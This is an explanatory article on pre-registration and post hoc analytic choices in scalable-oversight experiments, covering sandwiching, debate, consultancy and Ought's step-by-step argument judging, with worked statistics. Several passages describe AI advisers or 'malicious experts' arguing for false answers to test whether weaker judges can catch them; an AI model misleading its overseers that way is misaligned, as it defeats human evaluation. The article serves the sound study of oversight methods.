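# Pre-registration in AI alignment and oversight experiments, and the risks of choosing thresholds after seeing the data

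## Oversight experiments and the idea of pre-registration

Pre-registration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data, in a time-stamped form that nobody can later alter. Medical researchers adopted it first, followed by psychologists. It is also relevant to AI safety research on scalable oversight, meaning methods meant to let weaker judges, whether people or smaller AI models, reliably evaluate AI systems more capable than themselves. Experiments on these methods usually produce a score for how well the judges did. That score depends on which judges the researchers count, how they combine the judges' answers, and where they set the threshold for accepting a claim. When researchers make these choices after seeing the data, they can inflate the score without intending to.

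### Testing judges where somebody knows the answer

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training rewards answers that merely sound true. Testing whether a method helps such raters is difficult because nobody can say whether they are right on the questions that matter most, those beyond human expertise.

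The usual solution is to pick questions that are too hard for the judges but not for experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching", because the AI system is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who mark the result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points more accurate than they had been unaided.

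How far a success like this carries over to harder cases is debatable. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the factual exam questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from participants answering what they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest, a policy that helps less as models come to know more.

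Researchers compare several protocols, or rules for what a judge sees and does. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer that the experimenters assign. They assign the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 50%. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. Experimenters can also split an argument into steps and show each judge only one, as the research organisation Ought (2020) did with arguments about film reviews.

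The findings so far are mixed. Michael and colleagues used human debaters and a story that the judges could not read, and measured 84% accuracy after debate against 74% after consultancy. The difference vanished when GPT-4 argued instead. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when people read a debate, with no gain from consultancy. Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simple protocols they tried. Carro and colleagues had 507 human participants across five experiments, or roughly a hundred judgments in each. At that sample size, the standard error of a percentage near 50% is about five points. Gaps of ten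 or fifteen points matter, but a few choices in the analysis could create or erase one.

### Scoring a judge on ten claims

To define the usual measures, suppose several judges read arguments about ten claims, four of which are true. The judges jointly assign each claim a probability of being true, called its combined credence. The experimenters accept a claim when its credence exceeds a threshold, here 50%.

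| Claim | Truth | Combined credence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 90% | accept |
| B | true | 80% | accept |
| C | true | 70% | accept |
| D | true | 40% | reject |
| E | false | 62% | accept |
| F | false | 55% | accept |
| G | false | 45% | reject |
| H | false | 30% | reject |
| I | false | 20% | reject |
| J | false | 10% | reject |

The procedure accepts five claims. Three are true, and the other two, E and F, are false acceptances (false claims accepted as true). Its precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, is 3 in 5, or 60%. Its recall, the share of true claims that it accepts, is 3 in 4, or 75%. Its accuracy, the share of all claims that it correctly accepts or rejects, is 7 in 10, or 70%.

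Youden's J, a statistic from medical diagnosis, is the share of true claims accepted minus the share of false claims accepted. Here that is 3/4 − 2/6, or about 0.42. A J of zero means the procedure is no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, and a J of 1 means it separates them perfectly. A judge who rejected all ten claims would have an accuracy of 60%, because six of them are false, but a J of zero. J also doesn't depend on the mix of true and false claims. If there were twelve false claims instead of six, and the judges accepted true and false claims at the same rates as before, they would accept four false claims instead of two. Precision would drop from 60% to 43%, while recall and J would not change.

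The choice of measure can determine which judge ranks higher. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 model responses, about 8% of which broke a rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the innocent responses; the second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but the first has a higher J (0.61 to 0.49). They argue for using J, or a simple rescaling of it. Researchers most concerned about false acceptances might reasonably put precision first, as Ought did. But anyone who chooses the measure after seeing both judges' scores can choose which judge ranks higher.

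### Two meanings of "false positive"

Judges can also do well by luck. Researchers guard against this with a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as striking as the one they observed if there were no real effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The judges in the table got seven out of ten verdicts right. Flipping a fair coin for each claim would do at least that well 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill. Nine out of ten would be much stronger evidence, because coin flips would do at least that well only about 1% of the time.

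A type I error occurs when a study finds an effect that does not exist. Testing at the 0.05 level should limit these errors to 5% of studies in which no effect exists.

A false acceptance occurs when judges accept a false claim, whereas researchers make a type I error when they conclude that a judging procedure works and it doesn't. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "false positive" can mean either. Ought uses the phrase for a false claim that the judges accept, while *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) uses it for a study's mistaken finding. If judges in a debate experiment accept half the false claims they see, and the researchers correctly report that debate did not help, there is no type I error. A procedure that is no better than guessing in general might also happen to stop every false claim in one small sample. A paper reporting that it works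 would then contain a type I error, even though the judges accepted no false claims.

### Choices made after seeing the data

The 5% figure holds only if the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Often they would not have, because they decide along the way whether to collect more data, exclude some observations or combine two measures. Simmons and colleagues called these decisions "researcher degrees of freedom". Most of them have several defensible answers. In roughly 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers had discarded reaction times as too fast using cut-offs that included 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, none of which is necessarily wrong.

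If researchers run *k* independent tests where there is nothing to find, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 14% for three tests and 40% for ten. Real analytic choices are not independent, so Simmons and colleagues simulated their effect. They drew 15,000 samples of pure noise for each scenario, with a baseline of 20 observations in each of two groups. Measuring two outcomes, and counting a success on either one or on their average, raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding ten observations per group whenever the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%, the option of controlling for gender raised it to 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three conditions raised it to 12.6%. Combining all four raised it to 60.7%.

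They also produced a false finding with real people. According to their birth dates, students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had listened to an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). Every statement in the write-up was true, but it left out a third song, several other survey questions, and the researchers' checks for significance after roughly every ten participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

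None of this requires an intent to cheat. Simmons and colleagues blame the ambiguity of the decisions and the ordinary wish for a significant result. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, regret the term "researcher degrees of freedom" because it suggests people trying many analyses and keeping the best. They argue that a researcher can go wrong with a single test. Write the test as T(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ stands for all the analytic decisions. The p-value is valid if φ is fixed in advance. But if the decisions depend on the data, the test is really T(*y*; φ(*y*)), and other data would have led to a different test that seemed just as natural. They cite a study reporting that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. A pattern only in pink, or only in red, would also have fit the theory, and the researchers would not have felt that they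 had made a choice.

Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value is a claim about data nobody collected, so anyone who relies on one has to consider what the researchers would have done with those data. They grant that it is a little paradoxical to criticise people for analyses they never ran, and it can seem unfair. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, explains that each alternative path therefore counts as an additional test and raises the probability of a type I error.

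Oversight experiments also involve choices that can be made after seeing the data. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants in each of their two groups because that person had done far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions) and had also beaten the model. The paper discloses this reason, and it is a good one because such participants undermine the premise of sandwiching, but the exclusion still depended on the scores.

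The threshold is even easier to change after seeing the data. If it rises from 50% to 65% in the ten-claim example, claims E and F fall below it. Accuracy climbs to 90%, J goes from 0.42 to 0.75, and the coin-flip p-value falls from 0.17 to 0.01, although no judge has changed an answer. An analyst could take the 0.01 at face value only if they had settled on 65% beforehand, rather than finding it by trying thresholds.

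### Recording the plan first

Pre-registration keeps the choice of analysis from depending on the data. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, the key features of pre-registration are that, before observing the outcomes, researchers specify the design and analysis and post the plan in a repository where others can find it, and that they then report every analysis they planned.

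Pre-registration separates confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which looks for hypotheses in the data. Ordinary p-values apply to confirmatory analysis. *The preregistration revolution* calls the two "prediction" and "postdiction" and warns against mistaking postdiction for prediction. Exploration is no less valuable. Gelman and Loken say that pre-registration hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, whose most important hypotheses came from looking at the data. Where new data are easy to collect, they recommend exploring first and then repeating the experiment under a pre-registered protocol. They cite a study of political attitudes and perception by Brian Nosek and colleagues, who found a large, statistically significant relationship and then, before publishing, gathered a new sample with every decision fixed. The second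 experiment had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

Pre-registration constrains the type I error rate only if it includes an analysis plan. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* separates registering such a plan from registering a prediction. An oversight team might register the prediction that debate will beat consultancy but leave open the threshold, the exclusions and the measure of success. Readers would learn that the prediction came before the data, but the type I error rate would be no more constrained than without registration.

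The idea of pre-registration is much older than the current practice. Chambers and Tzavella (2022) recount in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* that the logician Charles Peirce wrote in 1878 that a hypothesis should be put as a question before anyone makes the observations that test it, and that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot insisted in the mid-twentieth century on keeping exploration and testing apart. In medicine, a 1997 US law made registration compulsory for clinical trials and led to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial only if the investigators had registered it by the time patients began to enrol, because the editors were concerned that doctors and researchers were seeing only some of the trials. Psychologists adopted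 pre-registration later, after the replication crisis. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites the best-known statistic from that crisis: in a large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeat experiments did.

Psychology journals then went further with the registered report, which *Cortex* and two others began offering in 2013. Authors submit their question, methods and analysis plan before doing the research. Reviewers criticise the plan while it can still change, and if they are satisfied, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results. This binds the journal as well as the researchers, unlike an ordinary pre-registration, and removes much of the reward for a positive finding. When the results are in, reviewers check that the authors kept to the protocol and that the conclusions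 follow from the evidence. Authors may still add analyses they had not planned if they label them as unplanned.

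## What a pre-registered experiment with human judges fixes in advance

A plan for an experiment with human judges has to specify what the researchers predict, how they will score an answer, who the judges are and how many, whom to exclude, how to combine separate judgments into a verdict, what instructions to give, which statistical test to run, and what result would count as support. The first of the two human studies by Recchia and colleagues is a good example to compare with this list. The researchers registered their analyses on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for study plans and data, and listed their departures from the plan in an appendix. They did not find the benefits they had hoped for, so they had an incentive to change the plan in their favor.

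The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person answered four two-choice questions: one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on surgery and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated, unaided, how probable they thought each answer was. They then questioned an AI model, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and stated their final probabilities. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand and recorded its answer, which they call its "guess". Each participant received three questions that the model had guessed correctly and one that it had got wrong, so the model alone scored exactly 75%.

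The design was two-by-two. Before the conversation, a random half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The researchers hoped this would counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Separately, a random half learned they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model worked well when an AI imitated it. Knowing about the bonus did not significantly change accuracy or how far people moved towards the model's guess.

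### Hypotheses, and what counts as support

The researchers tested eight hypotheses and tied each to a particular test and a particular pattern in the result.

| Hypothesis | Result | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| H1: talking to the model raises the probability judges give the correct answer | 52% to 75%, p < 0.001 | yes |
| H2: it raises their accuracy | 55% to 71%, p < 0.001 | yes |
| H3: assisted judges are more accurate than the model alone | 71% against 75%, p = 0.007 | no |
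| H4: judges move towards the model's guess | 53% to 81%, p < 0.001 | yes |
| H5: they move less when the guess is wrong | smaller shift, p = 0.02 | yes |
| H6: reading both arguments adds to the rise in H1 | p = 0.38 | no |
| H7: reading both arguments adds to the rise in H2 | p = 0.43 | no |
| H8: reading both arguments widens the gap in H5 | p = 0.48 | no |

H3 counts as a failure despite its small p-value because the difference went in the wrong direction. People who consulted the model did worse than the model did alone. If the plan had promised only to "compare" judges with the model, the same result could have been reported as a discovery. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025), a registered claim has more inferential value the more specific and falsifiable it is. The plan should also state whether a test is one-sided (looking for a difference in one direction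 only) or two-sided, because an analyst who switches to a one-sided test after seeing the direction of the difference doubles the type I error rate from 5% to 10%.

The hypotheses about arguments (H6 to H8) depend on a direct comparison between judges who had seen the arguments and judges who had not. This registered comparison found no significant benefit from the arguments. Judges who had not seen them scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.003), while judges who had seen them scored 73%, which was not significantly below the model (p = 0.37). This difference in significance does not show that the arguments removed the human disadvantage, because one result can be significant and another not when the two barely differ.

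Testing eight hypotheses also gives eight chances of a type I error. If none of the effects existed and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant about 34% of the time. Researchers can limit this by naming one primary hypothesis, or by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), which here gives 0.00625. The p-values for H1, H2 and H4 are well below the corrected threshold, but H5's is 0.02. Either threshold is defensible, but someone who picks one after seeing that p-value is choosing whether H5 succeeds. For their second study, the same researchers registered only three hypotheses, partly for this reason.

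### The outcome and its exact formula

An answer counted as correct if the participant assigned the correct option a probability above 50%. This rule needs registering because it determines the score for a "50–50" answer, which counted as wrong in this study but as half right in the researchers' second study. If people are undecided more often before talking to the model than afterwards, the first rule produces a larger gain in accuracy than the second from the same answers.

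For the hypotheses about probabilities, the researchers used log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), in which a move from 98% to 99% is larger than a move from 50% to 51%. Log-odds are infinite at 100%, so they capped probabilities at 99% and raised any below 1% to 1%. A judge who goes from 50% to complete certainty then moves by 4.6 units. With a cap of 99.9%, the same judge would have moved by 6.9, and a few very confident people would have had much more influence on the average. On the registered scale, participants shifted towards the model's guess by 1.51 units when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5 and 2.2 respectively.

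The choice of primary outcome matters even more than the formula, because it can reverse the result. Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had guessed wrong. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have been right in about 82% of the other cases. So they sided with the model about 82% of the time when it was right and about 62% of the time when it was wrong, for a Youden's J of roughly 0.2. Someone who always agreed with the model would have had a higher accuracy, 75%, but a J of zero.

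The apparent effect of the arguments also depends on the measure. The arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but they were associated with higher accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong and with worse Brier scores (0.376 with the arguments against 0.329 without, p = 0.006). A Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The researchers explain the difference in Brier scores by noting that participants without the arguments deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. Anyone free to choose the outcome measure after seeing the data could have reported that the arguments helped, made no difference or did harm.

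Naming the Brier score as the metric does not fully specify it, because two versions are in use, and one gives scores twice as large as the other. A judge who always answers 50% on questions with two possible answers scores 0.25 on the smaller scale and 0.5 on the larger. A score of 0.329 is therefore worse than always answering 50% on the smaller scale, but better on the larger.

### Judges, sample size and exclusions

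Because sandwiching needs judges who know less than the model, the researchers planned to recruit people in the United Kingdom who had no professional experience of medicine or law, had no experience of Lojban, and had already taken a reasoning test. If too few signed up, the plan let any British Prolific user with a 97% approval rate and a suitable computer take part. The researchers needed this fallback because people dropped out of a 20-person pilot at a very high rate. Some lawyers or nurses may have taken part as a result, but there cannot have been many, and they cannot have helped much, since unaided accuracy was only 55%. Without a written fallback, readers would have to wonder whether the researchers widened the pool because the first results disappointed them.

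The researchers chose the sample size using a power analysis, which calculates how often a study would detect an effect of a given size. They calculated that 192 people would give them an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between assisted judges and the model, which in this study is about four percentage points of accuracy. They replaced everyone they excluded until they reached this preset number, so the results did not determine when recruitment ended.

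That calculation covers only H3. The two groups in the argument comparison scored 73% and 69%, and a simple comparison of two groups of 96 would detect a true four-point gap only about 28% of the time. The failure of H6 and H7 is therefore weak evidence that reading both arguments is useless. Including a power calculation for every important hypothesis in the plan would have revealed this problem in time to recruit more people.

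The registered exclusions removed anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. Neither rule depends on whether the person answered the main questions correctly, whereas Bowman and colleagues excluded two participants for doing too well unaided. The exact time cutoff still needs to be fixed in advance. The instructions told people to expect to spend ten minutes or more on a hard question, and the median time was about seven minutes. A stricter analyst could have defended a seven-minute minimum, which would have excluded roughly half the sample.

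### Judgments per item, aggregation and threshold

With 192 people answering four questions each from a pool of 192 questions, each question received four judgments on average. The researchers scored every judgment separately. A plan has to specify this, because combining judgments is an obvious thing to try if the first result is disappointing. Suppose an analyst took the majority verdict of four judges on each question and counted a tie as half right. If the judges made mistakes independently, accuracy would rise from 71% to about 80%, putting the humans ahead of the model. The gain would probably be smaller, because the judges had all consulted the same model and would often have shared its mistakes, but a gain of only four points would reverse the direction of H3.

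Participants in this study earned the bonus if an AI that imitated their questioning strategy improved its accuracy on 72 other questions by at least ten percentage points. The starting accuracy was 75%, so the target was 85%. The best participant's strategy reached 84.9%, and the researchers reported that nobody had met the target. Researchers who set the threshold after seeing the data would very likely have counted 84.9% as a success.

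### Instructions

The plan should include the full text of the instructions, since the wording can change how much people trust the assistant. In this experiment, a comprehension question required participants to confirm that the assistant was right most of the time. That nudges them towards agreeing with it, which improves accuracy when the assistant is right on three questions in four. A warning that it was often wrong might have raised accuracy on the questions it got wrong and lowered accuracy on the rest.

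Everyone was also coached, based on earlier participants' strategies, to ask about specific facts, reset the conversation to see whether the model contradicts itself, and ask the model separately whether each answer is true or false. The experiment therefore tested whether written arguments help people who have already learned to cross-examine a model. The arguments might help people without that coaching more. If the plan had said only "participants receive guidance", a later team could not have repeated the comparison. Changing the instructions partway through causes further problems, as the researchers found in their second study.

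The plan should also name the exact model. The paper's introduction to the experiment lists GPT-4 as the model that scored 75% and wrote the arguments, but the method section and appendix list GPT-3.5.

### The statistical test

Answers from the same person or to the same question are not independent evidence. The researchers planned to account for this with mixed models, which are regressions that give each participant and each question its own adjustment, called a random effect, while estimating the effects of interest, such as the effect of reading the arguments. They also planned to control for question topic, awareness of the bonus, and scores on two short reasoning tests. If a plan doesn't specify the statistical test, an analyst can treat the answers as independent, average them for each person, or add and drop control variables, and each version gives a different p-value.

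The registered test did not work as planned. The plan contained a logical error. It nested participants within protocol (the arguments or no-arguments group) as a random effect, although nearly all of the models already included protocol as an effect to estimate. The researchers removed the nesting and reported that this did not meaningfully change any result. When they ran the models, some failed to converge, meaning that the software did not reach a stable estimate, and others gave "singular" fits, a sign that a model is too complex for the data. So the researchers also ran simplified versions without the extra controls and random effects, and published both sets side by side.

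The results of the full and simplified models agree wherever both exist. The full model never converged for H2 and H7, so the main test of whether arguments improve accuracy relies on the simplified model alone. That model treats a person's answers before and after the conversation as unrelated, which can overstate the noise in a change and make a real benefit harder to detect. A better plan would have listed which terms to drop, and in what order, if a model failed to converge. For their second study, the researchers registered conditions for switching to simpler models.

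### An exploratory finding and how to confirm it

On questions the model had guessed wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison. They call it exploratory in their results and discussion, but not in the abstract, where most readers will see the claim.

The finding is worth taking seriously because the p-value is very small and Zachary Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 when weak AI models judged debates. But the closest registered test, H8, showed no effect. Participants who read the arguments moved less towards the model's guess overall (1.07 log-odds units against 1.60), and there was no clear sign that they got better at telling when to resist it. General distrust would also raise accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong, but it should lower accuracy on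 the others, and the researchers did not see that drop.

The next step is a new study, which is what the textbook *Evaluating What Works* advises for unplanned subgroup results in its chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*. Its plan would make accuracy on questions that the model gets wrong the primary outcome, with new participants and preferably new questions. It would also need a larger sample, because effects that researchers notice for their size tend to shrink on repetition. With 96 people per group and one such question each, a p-value below 0.001 implies a gap of at least 23 percentage points, if the test was a simple comparison of proportions. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 12 points would require about 250 people per group. Giving each person mostly questions that the model gets wrong would reduce the number of people needed, but then it would be false to tell them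 that the model is usually right.

The plan would also have to define "wrong". In 20 of the 72 cases where participants overcame a wrong guess, the model had switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation, so those participants may just have agreed with it. In another 40, participants had found contradictions in the model's statements, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. A confirmatory study could count only conversations in which the model defended the wrong answer, or replace the live conversation with fixed text.

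Finally, the plan should limit how much the judges' accuracy may fall on questions the model answers correctly. These questions are three times as common as the rest, so a four-point loss on them would cancel a twelve-point gain on the others.

### When to depart from the plan

Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 pre-registered psychology studies against their plans. They found departures in all but two, and only one study disclosed every departure. They do not treat a departure as evidence of misconduct, and they call it bad statistical judgement to follow a plan with methodological faults. Devezer and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, likewise warn that strict adherence to a plan can commit researchers to an invalid analysis.

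The methodologist Daniël Lakens discusses five situations in which researchers may need to deviate, in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024). All five have a counterpart in the experiment on arguments:

- **Unforeseen events.** Too many people dropped out of the pilot.
- **Errors in the plan.** The registered formula nested participants within protocol.
- **Missing information.** Four participants seem to have entered the opposite of the answer they meant, and a plan with no rule for such slips leaves the analyst to decide what to do.
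- **Untested assumptions that prove false.** The data could not support such elaborate models.
- **Background hypotheses that prove false.** H5 is easiest to interpret if the model keeps defending its original guess, and it did not always do so.

Lakens judges a deviation by how it affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, which is how likely the test was to show that the claim was false if it was false. A deviation can increase or decrease severity. Correcting the nesting error made the analysis more valid, and it gave the researchers little room to steer the result because anyone could have spotted the error in the formula before there were any data. Dropping the four apparent slips would be harder to defend, because somebody would have to read the transcripts and decide what each participant had meant, knowing which answer was correct.

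Rubin (2025) objects that deviating from the plan in response to the data raises the type I error rate by an unknown amount, even if the deviation makes the conclusion more valid. This is a fair objection to the simplified models, which the researchers adopted only after the planned ones failed to converge. The harm is probably small here, because a model can fail to converge whatever the direction of the effect, and readers can compare the two versions for most of the hypotheses.

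Researchers can amend the plan until someone has seen the data; after that, they have to report any change as a deviation. The repository PsychArchives explains in *Update your preregistration* that an amended plan is stored as a new version with its own time stamp, and the old version stays on record. For deviations, Willroth and Atherton (2024) provide a table with one row per deviation, giving the original wording, the change, the reason, the stage at which it happened, and its likely effect on how readers should interpret the findings. A separate part lists "unregistered steps", the decisions that the plan was too vague to settle. They also recommend reporting the results of the original analysis wherever possible. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a protocol written before data collection for a study of attitudes to AI in facial surgery, includes a commitment to report deviations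 in such a table.

Being open about deviations seems to do researchers little harm. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (a significant negative effect) to 5 (a significant positive one). The average rating was 3.3 for deviations that the authors had reported and explained, and 1.3 for those that came to light only during peer review. The 34 editors were a fifth of those approached, and they may have been unusually keen on pre-registration.

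### The same choices without a registered plan

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Salman Rahman and colleagues, describes an experiment on COVID-19 claims that found a ten-point advantage for debate over consultancy. The paper reports ethics approval but mentions no registered plan in the main text or the appendices on method. Readers therefore can't check the analysis against a plan, and several of the choices could have affected the result.

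The most important thing to fix in advance is how judges are selected. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people, shortlisted 158 for clear and consistent responses and for demographic balance, and narrowed these to 68, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. All 68 judged in the consultancy phase. For the later debate phase, the researchers kept 51 of them, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised as a group than the consultancy judges, which may explain some of debate's ten-point advantage. Accuracy before the AI's arguments was similar in the two phases (63.2% for debate and 61.4% for consultancy), so the chosen judges did not know much more to begin with, but they may still have made better use of what they read. A pre-registered plan could have had the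 same people judge under both protocols in random order. Even without such a plan, the researchers could compare the 51 judges' debate results with their own earlier consultancy results, which would remove the effect of selection but not of practice.

They also discarded incomplete sessions and sessions with "abnormally short completion times", without giving a cut-off. When they examined whether judges' prior beliefs affected accuracy, they controlled for political stance in the consultancy protocol, but for urban, suburban or rural residence in the debate protocol. They chose the residence variable partly by stepwise selection, which adds or removes variables according to how well they fit the data.

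These later choices do not threaten the main result, a simple comparison of accuracy with p < 0.01. They matter more for the claim that debate "equalizes performance across belief groups". In consultancy, the odds of a correct answer for judges with mainstream views were 0.70 times those for sceptics (p = 0.11). In debate, they were 1.10 times those for sceptics (p = 0.66). The test of whether this ratio differs between the two protocols gave p = 0.13. Under a registered 0.05 rule, the claim would have counted as unsupported, as H8 did.

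## How judges' probabilities become a verdict

Recchia and colleagues scored every judgment separately. Experimenters who want a single verdict from several people judging the same claim need a rule for combining the answers, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. The clearest example is an experiment that William Saunders and colleagues at Ought published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

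### Judging an argument in pieces

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes an earlier attempt to find out whether people who each see one small piece of an argument can jointly judge the whole. Judges who could read at most 650 characters of a music review questioned two experts, one honest and one malicious, and then chose between their answers. Each question started a further contest over which expert's reply to believe, and in one extreme case a tree of 42 questions was still unfinished after two months. People also made careless mistakes, so Ought began giving the same task to several participants and taking a vote.

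In the 2020 experiment, experts wrote the whole argument in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false, and Ought treated that opinion as the correct answer. The expert then built the best case for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert added quotes from the review to undermine each step.

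Every argument came in three versions:

- At depth 0, judges saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it.
- At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim rested on quotes. One judge might see a subclaim with its quotes, while another saw the main claim with its subclaims.

No judge saw the full review. Judges gave a probability from 0% to 100% that the statement in front of them was true, given the evidence shown. Judges at the top of a depth-2 argument had to assume that all the subclaims were true.

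Ought accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step in its argument. This rule makes sense for an argument that needs all its steps, but a longer argument gives judges more chances to reject it by mistake.

The experts produced 51 arguments. Ought planned to analyse the 49 that had at least four judgments on every step. Of these, 24 supported true claims and 25 supported false ones. There were 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1, and 1,552 on the 207 steps at depth 2. Steps at depths 1 and 2 averaged about seven judgments each. Ought reports an average of 18.86 at depth 0, but 826 judgments on 49 claims comes to 16.86.

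### The percentile and the threshold

Ought needed two settings, an aggregation percentile and a threshold, to turn these credences into verdicts. The percentile determines which point in the range of judges' credences represents the group, and a step passes if the credence at that point exceeds the threshold.

Suppose four judges give a step credences of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. There are three gaps between the four numbers, so the 25th percentile lies a quarter of the way along three gaps, or three-quarters of the way across the first. That gives 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5%. With a threshold of 23%, the step fails. At other percentiles the same four answers can pass:

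| Aggregation percentile | Combined credence | Verdict with a 23% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.3% | reject |
| 25th | 17.5% | reject |
| 50th | 25% | accept |
| 75th | 32.5% | accept |

A low percentile gives more power to sceptics. At the 1st percentile, the most sceptical judge almost has a veto. If one judge says 10% and the other three say 100%, the combined credence is 12.7%. The others can raise the combined credence above the threshold only when the sceptic is already within a point or two of it. The 50th percentile is the median, which a single extreme answer barely affects. At a high percentile, a few enthusiastic judges can get a step accepted even if most of the others doubt it.

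There was good reason to favour sceptical judges in this experiment, because Ought found that judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average credence was above 50% even when the statement was false. Averaging the credences would therefore have let through more false claims than giving extra weight to strong doubt, which was rarer and more informative.

### Why the number of judges matters

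Under a veto rule, where one rejection is enough to reject a step, adding judges makes it more likely that a sound step is rejected. Suppose each judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound step. The step passes four judges 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, but passes twelve judges only 0.95¹² = 54% of the time. Under a median rule, adding judges makes a wrong rejection less likely, because about half of them would have to make the mistake at once.

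The risk also grows with the number of steps. Ought's depth-2 arguments averaged 4.2 steps and about 32 judgments per argument. If any judge could veto an argument and each judgment had a 5% error rate, a sound argument of that size would survive only about 20% of the time. An error rate of 2.2% would lead to the rejection of more than half of such arguments.

Ought set a minimum of four judgments per step but did not control the total. It collected more when it could, partly to keep participants supplied with work, and tried to avoid showing anyone several steps of the same argument. Under a near-veto, scheduling therefore affected a claim's chance of acceptance. If the arguments for false claims attracted more judgments, the procedure would look better at catching falsehoods than it was. Ought published its data, so an analyst could check for this by repeatedly drawing four judgments at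 random from each step and recalculating the verdicts.

### The best settings for each depth

Ought prioritized precision, so for each depth it searched separately for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
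| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Youden's J | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The results seem to improve steadily with depth, but the three columns use very different rules. At depth 2, a claim passes if almost no judges put any step below 23%. At depth 1, about 70% of the judges have to be above 69%. At depth 0, only a little over a quarter have to be above 59%. It is hard to think of a theory of judgment that would have led anyone to choose these rules beforehand. Different depths may well need different settings, since a depth-2 argument faces more judgments, but that would not explain why a minority of confident judges can pass a claim at depth 0 while a few doubtful judges can block one at depth 2.

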